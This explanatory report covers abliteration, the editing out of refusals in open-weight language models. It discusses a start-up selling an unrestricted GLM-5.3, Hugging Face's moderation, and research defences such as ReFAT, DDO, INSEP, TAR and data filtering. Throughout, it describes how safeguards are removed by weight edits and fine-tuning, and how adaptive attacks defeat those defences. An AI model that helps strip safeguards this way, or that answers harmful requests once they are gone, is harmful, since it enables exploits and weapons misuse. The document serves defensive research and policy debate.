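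At the time, Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one without restrictions. By 22 July, The Stack, a technology news site, had attributed the attack to a rogue OpenAI model. If that is right, removing every modified model from the internet would not have prevented the attack.

### A modified model as a paid service

The Palo Alto start-up is called Abliteration, after the technique. It launched its edited GLM-5.3 on 31 August, three days after Z.ai published the weights, and runs the model for customers who send requests over the internet. Z.ai's licence does not prevent this because, according to noze.it's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, only hosting businesses with revenue above $10 billion have to pass its security review.

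On its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the company advertises to red teams, which look for weaknesses in an organisation's systems by attacking them with its permission. It also names defence contractors, researchers, and trust and safety teams, which handle abuse on online services.

A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, and cannot make images or video. On another page, *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, the company restricts the service to authorised security testing and research, and requires customers to have explicit written authorisation for any system they target. It says it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts.

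Customers can also write their own rules for which requests the service should allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate. These rules would help a bank control how its employees use the model, but they do not restrain a customer who is the attacker. The requirement for written authorisation works only if someone checks the document. By default, the company keeps no record of what customers ask or what the model answers. Security testers have good reason to want this, since their work exposes a client's weaknesses, but it leaves the company little to examine if someone later reports abuse.

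According to the company, the edit leaves the model's reasoning and coding abilities unchanged. Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) reports the company's own test results, which include 84.5% on CyberGym and 105 exploit-building tasks completed in two hours. Z.ai had published the same two figures for the unmodified GLM-5.3. Abliteration usually changes scores at least slightly, so the company may have reused Z.ai's results instead of testing its own version.

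The edit may also change behaviour that such tests miss. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) studied 21,600 weekly up-or-down calls that models made under uncertainty, and found that removing refusals affected how they decide. These were not security decisions, but security teams often ask a model to judge whether an alert is real. A change in how readily it flags alerts as real could matter more to them than a point lost on a coding test.

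Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the launch alarming. McGuire objected that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation, and that US technology was helping people develop and run such models. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted that companies would sell jailbroken versions of well-known models in a grey market. Gizmodo considered it reckless to remove all safeguards because models refuse too often.

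These critics are right that hosting a model adds risk beyond releasing its weights. As Pixel Magazine points out, a service that saves security teams the cost of graphics processors also makes misuse easier. This matters most for very large models, which few people could afford to run themselves.

However, a hosted model is easier to regulate than a download. The company handles every request and can close accounts, so a government could require it to verify customers or keep records. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, recommends extending safety obligations to inference providers, the companies that run models for others. This would address much of McGuire's complaint without restricting the release of weights. But criminals who can afford the hardware may prefer to run a model privately, where no company can cut them off.

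The company added a cheaper service on 23 October, based on a smaller model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That week developers were rushing to repair the newly disclosed flaws in PHP, which about seven in ten websites use. The company described the service as suitable for "defenders", but Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, pointed out that attackers might want it too. During such a rush both groups need working exploits, which defenders can use to test their repairs. A lower price helps both groups, and the company's announcement contains no evidence that it helps defenders more.

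### What Hugging Face forbids

In early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that was explicitly marketed for offensive cyber use. In November Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had several modified models on the site, including another edited GLM-5.3. Other accounts were advertising models for attacks, and the makers of one claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

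Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". It also prohibits content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", such as viruses. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded these rules in May 2026.

Neither rule fits a general-purpose model well. The first depends on the maker's purpose, but someone who wants a hacking tool and someone who wants help with a crime novel may produce nearly identical weights. In practice it mainly applies to models openly advertised for attacks, and an uploader can avoid it by rewriting the description. The second is worded as though a model acted by itself, but a model writes nothing until someone prompts it. If the rule covers every model that will produce attack code on request, it probably covers the official GLM-5.3 too.

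A ban based on a model's purpose would explain the October removal, but not why similarly advertised models stayed up. Hugging Face may act mainly on complaints, or it may not have reviewed the other models.

The policy also lets Hugging Face moderate content outside the listed categories as new risks emerge, though ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets out no criteria, process or notice. According to ConductAtlas, uploaders must also reduce the risk of misuse before they publish anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. This duty arguably applies to almost every abliterated language model, because such models can write terrorist propaganda, and removing refusals does the opposite of what the duty requires. Hugging Face evidently does not interpret it so broadly, since the site hosts thousands of these models.

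In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face acknowledged that openness means less control over risk, and that models are hard to moderate because they change quickly and can produce many kinds of content. Judging a model takes more work than judging a photograph, because a moderator has to run the model and ask it questions to learn what it will do.

Hugging Face could stop judging a model's purpose and instead restrict any model that answers more than a set share of harmful requests in a test. Uploaders would find this rule harder to evade by changing a model's description. The uploader of the removed model claims that the edited GLM-5.3 still on the site refuses only 7.5% of such requests, which would put it over almost any limit. But the same limit would catch base models that never learned to refuse, which researchers use constantly, and perhaps some official releases with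 weak refusals. The company would have to write exceptions for these, which would bring back some of the judgments about purpose.

### Arguments over mass distribution

Some legitimate work does require a model that answers requests that are openly harmful. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told the US broadcaster NPR that models without refusals could help catch bad actors and support cybersecurity research. Hunter, the counterterrorism scientist, said police might use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. A company training a filter to recognise abuse needs many examples of it. These uses are a better argument for modified models than the July incident, because an unmodified model would usually refuse to help with them.

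The developer of a popular removal tool compares AI to a search engine, arguing that people can use any tool for many purposes, so criminals will use models too, and that a model without refusals is just "an answering machine". The comparison is reasonable for a chatbot that repeats public information, but much less convincing for a model that can build an exploit and carry out parts of an attack by itself, which no search engine does.

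The developer's political argument is stronger. A few companies decide what their models will discuss, and the developer says existing power structures will become permanent if only powerful people have unrestricted models. Vetted access does favour established organisations over independent researchers. But open weights provide much of the remedy even when refusals are left in place. Most people who want a capable model outside a company's control can already download an official one, and removing its refusals matters only for the requests it would refuse.

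Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves but objects to offering everyone models with refusals already removed. He called Hugging Face's collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic".

There are a few signs of such interest. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an uncensored model to research the explosives needed to destroy a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended a tool for removing refusals to a user who wanted AI to make scam calls. Neither report involves a completed crime, and boasts in chat rooms are poor evidence of what people have done. But both involve people looking for help, and easy access makes the biggest difference to them.

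Wright argues in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (2026) that fears about open-weight models have at least as much to do with winning the AI race within the United States as with safety. Others in the debate also have commercial interests, since CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks and the start-up sells the models.

Arditi, whose 2024 paper with colleagues provided the scientific basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." His ambivalence is understandable, because the paper's argument about marginal risk concerned a method that readers would have to apply themselves, and it does not settle whether a large website should offer thousands of finished models. Even Fasano and colleagues, who think GLM-5.3 significantly increases what attackers can do, say its capabilities can also help people secure their systems.

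### What a platform could do

Hugging Face has several options short of banning all modified models. Each would also affect people with legitimate reasons to use them.

| Measure | What it could achieve | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Makes a model harder for casual users to find | Researchers can no longer study it or repeat earlier tests; security teams may turn to less trustworthy sites |
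| Gating, or approval before download | Slows casual misuse and records who downloaded the model | Delay and loss of privacy; students and independent researchers may fail checks designed for companies |
| Labels | Warns people who might install a modified model by mistake | Very little, though employers may block labelled models |
| Limits on copying | Reduces the number of versions that run on ordinary computers | People without expensive hardware lose the only versions they can use |

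Taking models down is the simplest measure, but it depends on other sites doing the same. The developer of the tool that removes refusals is already working to keep it available in case platforms take down abliterated models. Takedowns therefore make most sense for models whose makers openly advertise them for attacks, because the policy is clearest there and other users lose the least.

Labels are the least burdensome measure but would do little about deliberate misuse. They may even help people find the models, since many uploaders already advertise that their models don't refuse.

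Limits on copying would be difficult to enforce. A platform can automatically recognise identical files, but compressing a model changes the numbers in its file, so the compressed copy no longer matches the original. Hugging Face could follow the links uploaders provide from a copy to its source, but an uploader avoiding the limit could leave the link out.

The edited GLM-5.3 that Stokel-Walker found is weakly gated. Users can download it once they accept its conditions, which will do little to deter a criminal. A stronger gate would verify who users are and why they want the model, but an approved user could still republish the weights elsewhere.

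Strong gating would be most reasonable for the largest and most capable modified models. GLM-5.3 takes up about 377 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, so people who can run it usually have a substantial budget or the backing of an employer or university. An identity check would be a relatively small burden for them. Hobbyists mostly use much smaller models, which are less useful for serious attacks and could stay freely available. Hosted services would need the same check, because anyone who failed it on Hugging Face could otherwise rent access to a similar model.

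## Training refusals to survive editing

Developers cannot stop people from editing a published model, but they can try to build refusals that survive editing. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this since 2024. In the original papers, edited models answered more than 80% of harmful requests without a defence and less than 10% with the best defences. Other groups have since retested some of these defences with different attacks or on different models and found much less protection.

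The developer has to apply the defence before release and keep the unprotected version private, or people can edit that version instead. Publishing the pretrained version of the same model also weakens the protection, because that version never learned to refuse.

### Practising without the refusal direction

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to resist them. It is usually slow, because a program has to keep searching for new attacks. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) examined four kinds of jailbreak prompt on three models. All four pushed activations away from refusal, along roughly the same direction that Arditi and colleagues had identified. When the researchers restored the activations' usual level along that direction, the jailbreaks stopped working. They therefore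 proposed deleting the direction during training as a faster substitute for searching for many different attacks.

Their method, ReFAT, works as follows:

1. The training program computes the model's current refusal direction from a small sample of harmful and harmless requests.
2. It gives the model a harmful request and, with probability *p*, deletes the direction from the activations.
3. It adjusts the weights to make a refusal more likely, whether or not the direction is there.
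4. It also trains the model to answer harmless requests, with the activations left alone.
5. It recomputes the direction every four steps, because training keeps changing it.

The training minimises this quantity, averaged over the examples:

loss = −*p* · log P(refusal, direction deleted) − (1 − *p*) · log P(refusal, direction present) − log P(helpful answer to a harmless request)

With *p* = 0, this is ordinary refusal training. The first term changes the result because the model can reduce it only by learning some other basis for refusing.

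Yu and colleagues then deleted the direction from the finished models and measured how often the models gave harmful answers. They also measured how often the same models, without the deletion, answered harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmful answers, original | After ordinary refusal training | After ReFAT | Harmless requests answered, original → ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 97.2% → 97.6% |
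| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 92.4% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% | 89.2% → 88.7% |

The original Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the requests without an attack, so ReFAT brought the attacked model back to about its normal level. General-knowledge scores changed by less than one percentage point, and conversation scores fell slightly. The figures for harmless requests may look slightly better than they should, because the training data included 150 examples from the same collection as the test. Some jailbreak prompts still worked on the protected Llama model, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of language in the examples they used to compute the direction.

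*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a similar method, DeepRefusal, which also deletes the direction at random during fine-tuning. Deleting it too rarely left the model poorly prepared, while deleting it too often made the model refuse many harmless requests. Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal uses one fixed direction, which gave a better balance in its tests than recomputing it. DeepRefusal also trains the model to refuse after a compliant answer has begun.

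In both methods, the practice attack changes activations and leaves the weights alone. Abliteration changes the weights, so Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, rehearse that instead. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), makes a temporary edited copy of the model at each training step, choosing the edit that weakens refusals most. It then changes the real weights so that the edited copy becomes worse at producing harmful answers. The objective is

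loss = −γ₁ · log(CE(edited copy, harmful answers) + ε) + γ₂ · CE(real model, desired answers)

CE stands for cross-entropy, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, and ε is a small constant. The first term falls as the edited copy becomes less likely to give harmful answers. The second term keeps the model the developer will release likely to give desirable answers.

ART reduced the rate of harmful answers after an edit from 93% to 49% in Gemma 3 1B and from 99% to 65% in Llama 3.1 8B. The protected Gemma model also refused 11% of ordinary harmless instructions, none of which it had refused before. That is a serious drawback for a defence that still fails about half the time, and Kuo and colleagues present ART only as a first attempt.

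### Longer and more varied refusals

Models tend to refuse in the same few words, often beginning with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity concentrates the refusal signal and makes it easy to remove. They trained models to give longer refusals that combine a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. For example, a model asked how to forge email addresses for a scam first explains what email spoofing is, then declines to help and describes the harm that fraud causes.

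The method uses ordinary fine-tuning, with no special objective. GPT-4o wrote extended refusals for 4,289 harmful requests, and the researchers mixed these with 5,711 examples of normal instructions and answers to keep the models useful. They then edited the protected and unprotected models and tested them on 550 other harmful questions.

| Model | Refusals with ordinary training, before → after the edit | Refusals with extended refusals, before → after the edit |
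|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% |

Refusals fell by at most 9.1 percentage points in the protected models and by 78 to 80 points in the others. These figures support the paper's summary, which gives a drop of at most 10% with the defence and 70% to 80% without it. The 10% limit depends slightly on the classifier used to judge refusals, though. With a second classifier, the edited 1.5-billion-parameter model's refusal rate was 89.3% instead of 96.7%.

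The defence lowered the models' scores on a general-knowledge test by between 0.6 and 1.3 points and raised their perplexity by about 10% to 18%. Users would also have to read longer refusals, which Abu Shairah and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback.

Editing a protected model did more damage than editing an ordinary one. The perplexity of the smaller Qwen model rose from 26.7 to 49.5, and about 11% of the Llama model's answers became incoherent. The damage helps the defender because it makes the edited model less useful. It also makes the refusal figures harder to interpret, because the main judge sorted answers into safe and unsafe and may have counted some incoherent answers as refusals.

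*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers some support for the explanation. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, training on refusal examples with repetitive openings produced changes concentrated in a few directions. More varied openings spread those changes out and made refusals harder to remove. If this holds in larger models, a developer might get part of the benefit by varying how refusals begin, without making them longer.

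### Decoys and overlapping signals

Someone who wants to delete the refusal direction first has to find it. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, try to make that person find the wrong one. Their defence, DDO, takes over a few neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks that normally contribute little. When a request produces a strong refusal signal, these neurons add a much larger signal in a direction at right angles to refusal. If the request's component along the refusal direction is *a*, the size of the decoy is proportional to

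β*a*² · σ(β*a*)

where β is a setting and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The decoy is almost absent when *a* is strongly negative and grows with the square of *a* when it is large and positive, so harmful requests set off far bigger decoys than harmless ones.

Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by 3 units along the refusal direction, and the decoys add a difference of 12 units at right angles to it. The total difference has a length of √(3² + 12²), or about 12.4. An editor who estimates the refusal direction from this difference gets a direction whose cosine similarity with the true one is only 3 ÷ 12.4, or about 0.24. Muhamed and colleagues prove a general version of this bound, in which the editor's estimate can overlap less with the refusal direction as the decoys get stronger relative to the refusal signal.

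Decoys in random directions barely helped, so the researchers train them while the rest of the model stays frozen. The objective has four parts:

loss = λ₁L(refuse) + λ₂L(retain) + λ₃L(confuse) + λ₄L(first word)

The first part rewards refusals of harmful requests, and the second penalises any change in how the model answers harmless ones. The third simulates an edit and penalises the difference it makes to the model's output. The fourth makes the reply start as a refusal, because otherwise the model could learn to begin with "Sure" and then refuse mid-sentence.

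| Model | Harmful answers after a standard edit, original → DDO | Harmless requests answered, original → DDO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.1% → 1.8% | 94.8% → 91.6% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 84.9% → 5.0% | 98.0% → 93.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7% → 8.0% | 94.8% → 100.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5% → 0.0% | 80.4% → 83.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% → 0.0% | 94.0% → 92.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0% → 2.0% | 96.8% → 90.8% |

Llama 3 8B lost 1.3 points on general knowledge, and its conversation score fell from 7.89 to 7.38 out of 10. Running one configuration takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with one to 15 hours for the trained defences in the same tests. The researchers tried about 30 configurations per model, which would take around an hour, but that is still short enough to repeat for every release.

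Muhamed and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the decoys and adapted to them. In the worst case, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 65% of the time, even with a version of DDO designed for stronger attacks. The best of the trained defences did only slightly better, at 58%.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) hides the signal in another way, by replacing the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes. It then corrects the parts of the model that read these substitutes so that the model's normal behaviour stays the same. After an edit, refusal scores were only 2.16 points higher with the defence than without it on Llama 3 8B, and 14.70 points higher on Gemma 2 9B. On Gemma, however, the defence reduced the model's usefulness more, and the rate of harmful output stayed about the same.

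A newer defence from the bank JPMorgan Chase reduces the difference that an editor looks for. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, measure how far apart harmful and harmless requests are along the refusal direction:

separability = (difference between the two averages)² ÷ (sum of the two variances)

If harmful requests average 6 along the direction, harmless ones average 2, and each group has a variance of 1, separability is 4² ÷ 2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 4.2 and 4.0, separability drops to 0.2² ÷ 2 = 0.02. The two groups overlap almost completely, so comparing them gives little information about how the model refuses.

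A model could achieve this overlap by losing its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which would destroy refusal altogether. INSEP therefore adds three terms that preserve the original behaviour:

loss = λ₁ · (separability ÷ its starting value) + λ₂ · R + λ₃ · C + λ₄ · P

R keeps the original model's refusals likely, and C keeps its helpful answers likely. P trains the model to refuse even when its reply has started to comply. At each step, the program works on the requests that are still easiest to separate. Because the model has to keep refusing, it must come to rely on information that remains after the estimated direction is deleted.

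On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP cut the average harm score after a standard edit from 0.801 to 0.052, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's general knowledge was unchanged, and the share of harmless requests it answered fell by about one percentage point. The strongest of the five attacks that Brugere and colleagues tried produced a harm score of 0.171.

### Rehearsing fine-tuning

An attacker can also remove refusals by fine-tuning, and some defences prepare for that instead. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, use two nested loops in a method called TAR. In the inner loop, the training program plays the attacker and fine-tunes the model on harmful examples for 64 steps. In the outer loop, it checks how harmful the attacked model has become and adjusts the weights from before the attack, so that the same attack would achieve less next time.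 The objective is to minimise

λ₁ · average over attacks of L(safety, attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L(retain, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. For refusals, the safety term is the DPO loss, which is low when the attacked model favours refusals over harmful answers. The other term penalises worse predictions on ordinary text and changes in the model's activations on that text.

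TAR did not protect refusals very well, and it made the model much worse at conversation. After five fine-tuning attacks on Llama 3 8B, jailbreak prompts worked an average of 63.9% of the time on the protected model and 72.5% on the original. The protected model's conversation score was 6.3 out of 10, down from 8.1.

The method was more effective at suppressing knowledge. On multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, the protected model averaged 35.2% after up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. Guessing would give 25%, and a model without the defence scored 70.5%. But the defence also lowered accuracy in other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

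A related approach, SEAM, trains the model so that any training step toward harmful answers also worsens its answers to ordinary questions. The more an attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful material, the less useful it becomes for anything.

### Why success against one attack may not carry over

Adversarial training optimises a model to withstand the attacks used in training. Once those attacks fail, the training does not favour robustness to other attacks, and the new refusals may rely on something that a different attack disrupts. Attackers have the advantage of choosing their method last, when they can study the finished weights and make as many attempts as time and money allow.

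How well ReFAT protects a model can depend heavily on the attack. Muhamed and colleagues tested a publicly released version of Llama 3 8B protected with it. The model gave harmful answers only 4.4% of the time under edits like the one ReFAT rehearses, but 85.3% of the time under another attack on the weights, hardly better than the original model's 88.7%. Under the same attack, the rate was 18% with DDO and 1.3% with RepBend, which reshapes the model's internal representations by training. The ReFAT version also answered only 60.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, far below the 97.6% that Yu and colleagues had reported for their own model.

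Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences, under five attacks and on eight models. Each of the six did worse than no defence at all on at least one model, and ReFAT did worse on five. These results come from a combined score that also takes account of usefulness:

score = (1 − harm) × (the lowest of coherence, directness and the share of harmless requests answered) × general knowledge retained

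Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. Without these two measures, a broken model can look very safe. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training, reduced the harm score of Llama 3.2 1B to 0.003, but the model refused 86% of harmless requests, which capped its combined score at 0.997 × 0.14, or about 0.14. Truong's method reduced the harm score of Gemma 2 2B to 0.007, but only 17% of the model's answers addressed the question.

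INSEP had the highest average score on all eight models. Its lead may be exaggerated, because Brugere and colleagues ran the other defences with their published default settings, which their developers had often chosen for different models. When they tuned several of these defences on Qwen2.5 7B, most scores improved, but the best of the other defences still had a lower average score than INSEP had against the attack that weakened it most.

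Averages across attacks can also hide a serious weakness, because an attacker can use whichever attack works best. A defence that allows 5% harmful answers under each of four attacks but 85% under a fifth averages only 21%. Brugere and colleagues therefore also report the worst case. INSEP's score fell by 7% when they switched from the average to the worst case, compared with an average fall of 36%.

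No one has yet compared INSEP directly with DDO, which came out after Brugere and colleagues ran their tests. Brugere and colleagues also did not test INSEP against attackers who search for a new direction on the protected model. Given this gap, their description of INSEP as a way to make attacks harder is reasonable.

### Why fine-tuning defences did poorly against editing

TAR and SEAM are designed to make training a model to be harmful slow or self-destructive. But an attacker usually doesn't need that training, because the model already has the knowledge from pretraining and editing removes its refusals without further training. When Kuo and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with defences of this kind, the model still answered most harmful requests after an edit.

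One version of TAR in the same study resisted editing much better, giving harmful answers to 26% of one set of questions after editing. But its general-knowledge score was only 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the original model. In a separate experiment with TAR on the same base model, the edited model gave harmful answers to 83% of the same set of questions. A single result for a named defence can therefore be misleading without details of how the researchers trained the model and how much the training reduced its general knowledge.

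Defenses against editing can also fail against fine-tuning. ART made Llama 3.1 8B more resistant to editing but had no effect on fine-tuning attacks, which succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. Combining ART with TAR helped against both, though the rate of harmful answers still reached 43% after fine-tuning and 67% after an edit. DDO and INSEP were designed to resist editing, and neither paper tested its method against fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning alone is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance.

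### What a test of durability needs

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and another defence against fine-tuning, RepNoise, which pushes the model's representations of harmful text toward random noise. They used only the kinds of attack that the defences were claimed to resist, but small changes in the tests still made both look much weaker.

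One reason was random variation between runs. The original RepNoise tests had none, so repeating them would always give the same result. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of training examples, and found that changing the seed alone could make either defence fail. An attacker can easily try several times, so evaluators should also repeat each attack and report the worst run alongside the average. Brugere and colleagues follow this advice by training each defence three times and repeating several of the attacks three times on each version.

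Results also varied with the attack software, modest changes to its settings, and the template around each test question. Evaluators therefore have to vary these details, because a defence that works under only one setup offers little security. They also need to look for side effects, which take considerable effort to find.

Qi and colleagues also ask developers to state exactly which attacks a defence is meant to withstand. They compare this with the ratings for household safes, where TL-15 certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for DDO would be that it resists standard edits by someone who doesn't fine-tune the model and has no access to the unprotected version. This is much narrower than calling a model's refusals tamper-proof, but buyers and regulators could check it.

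Comparing defences is difficult because most papers choose their own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis in the reproducibility and realism of evaluations, and offers a shared set of tests to address it. It reports results for nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. Shared tests make it harder for researchers to pick attacks that suit their method, though developers may eventually train models to pass those particular tests.

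A developer still has to test the model with its refusals removed, in case the defence fails. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were testing this thoroughly. Hardened refusals would make such tests more important, because a developer who trusts the defence might release a more capable model.

### The value of partial protection

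Even an imperfect defence could prevent some misuse. If it defeated the automated software, it would stop people who lack the skill to remove refusals without that software. Muhamed and colleagues designed DDO with this group in mind.

Partial protection is less useful when people share their results, because one skilled person can get past a defence and everyone else can use the result. It may therefore delay the first modified version of a popular model but make little difference after that. It could help more with obscure models that few skilled people bother to modify. The models that companies have released so far show no clear trend toward sturdier refusals. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that refusals were not uniformly harder to remove from newer releases than from older ones.

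*Fool's Gold* (2026) assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusals. Its defence makes the model give false answers afterward, so that the attacker cannot trust what it produces. This could waste a criminal's time, but it would also mislead a security researcher who had removed the refusals for a legitimate reason. *Fool's Gold* suggests that the defence could work alongside DDO, with decoys protecting the refusals and false answers as a fallback.

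All the defences that protect refusals leave the harmful knowledge in the model. Kuo and colleagues conclude that truly robust protection will have to remove that knowledge.

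## Filtered training data and the gpt-oss release tests

Developers can prepare an open release in two ways that do not depend on refusals. They can keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model has less to reveal once someone removes its refusals. They can also remove the model's refusals before release and test what it will then do. Researchers published a detailed study of each approach in August 2025. In the first study, models trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as models protected afterward. In the second, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss without its refusals would add little to the dangers of models people could already download, which contributed to its decision to release the weights.

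### Leaving out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some saw all of the text, and others saw a version without documents related to biological threats. The researchers designed a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. About 92% of the documents pass at this point because they contain fewer than two of the terms.
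2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted material. The program discards those above a set score.

Searching for words takes little computation, so the filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. For most of the data, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word search flagged, because they preferred losing harmless text to missing something harmful. This removed 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. They used the classifier in only one version, for a short final phase of training, where it reduced the share of discarded documents from 9.4% to 5.0%. The results therefore mostly come from a crude filter, and a more selective one might keep more ordinary biology text.

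O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover some of the knowledge needed to make a weapon. A model can score 46% without that knowledge by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second, harder test, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them.

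The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder test and lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. Their scores for common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology did not drop noticeably.

None of these models had refusals to remove, because the researchers did not train them as assistants. The low scores reflect missing knowledge, which abliteration would not restore. O'Brien and colleagues tried altering the models' activations to draw out hidden knowledge. This raised scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the harder test, so they suspect it mainly helped the models guess.

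### Hostile training and looked-up facts

An attacker can try fine-tuning a filtered model on text about the subjects removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this to their models with 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps, and the filtered models still resisted. Earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not give the filtered models this knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its own activations on harmful text.

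In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is a modest attack. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to start such a run could let it continue. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text would be harder to obtain than computing. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and it covers only harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material. That would stop most individuals, but not necessarily an attacker with machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumed an attacker of this kind.

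A filtered model can still use dangerous facts supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

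O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is reassuring when the person needs a single fact, but less so when the model can search the web by itself, combine many papers and explain them to a beginner. In OpenAI's tests, web browsing was one of the two main reasons the altered gpt-oss improved at biology.

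The researchers also added false biology to the training data, to misinform the models rather than only leave them ignorant. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false text made them more familiar with the subject.

### Facts are easier to filter than skills

Filtering works best when an ability depends on precise facts that appear in few documents, as is often the case in biology. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that a model learns experimental conditions and results from particular documents and cannot easily work them out by general reasoning. The US company, which released its own open-weight models in July 2026, calls filtering promising but still an open research question. A capable model might deduce some of what the filter removed, and it may not be possible to separate dangerous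 knowledge cleanly from ordinary knowledge.

General tendencies are much harder to filter out. Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues had separately removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to attempt a harmful request, and that it may need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. If so, filtering cannot replace refusal training, though it can limit the information a model can provide after someone removes its refusals.

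Filtering out material that teaches computer attacks is another problem because it overlaps with ordinary programming. A word such as "pathogen" can flag a document for closer review, but manuals on memory, networks and debugging are as useful to a web developer as to an attacker. Removing them would make the model worse at the work most customers want from it.

OpenAI's tests support this view. Wallace and colleagues found that when gpt-oss failed at security tasks, the cause was usually a general weakness in working independently, such as poor use of time, trouble with tools or giving up on promising ideas too early. Developers are trying hard to fix these weaknesses for commercial reasons. GLM-5.3 is further evidence, since it learned much of its skill at building exploits by practising during post-training, and filtering the pretraining text would not have removed what it learned then.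 A developer can leave out exercises that reward finding security flaws, but the model would probably still gain some of the skill from practice at ordinary programming.

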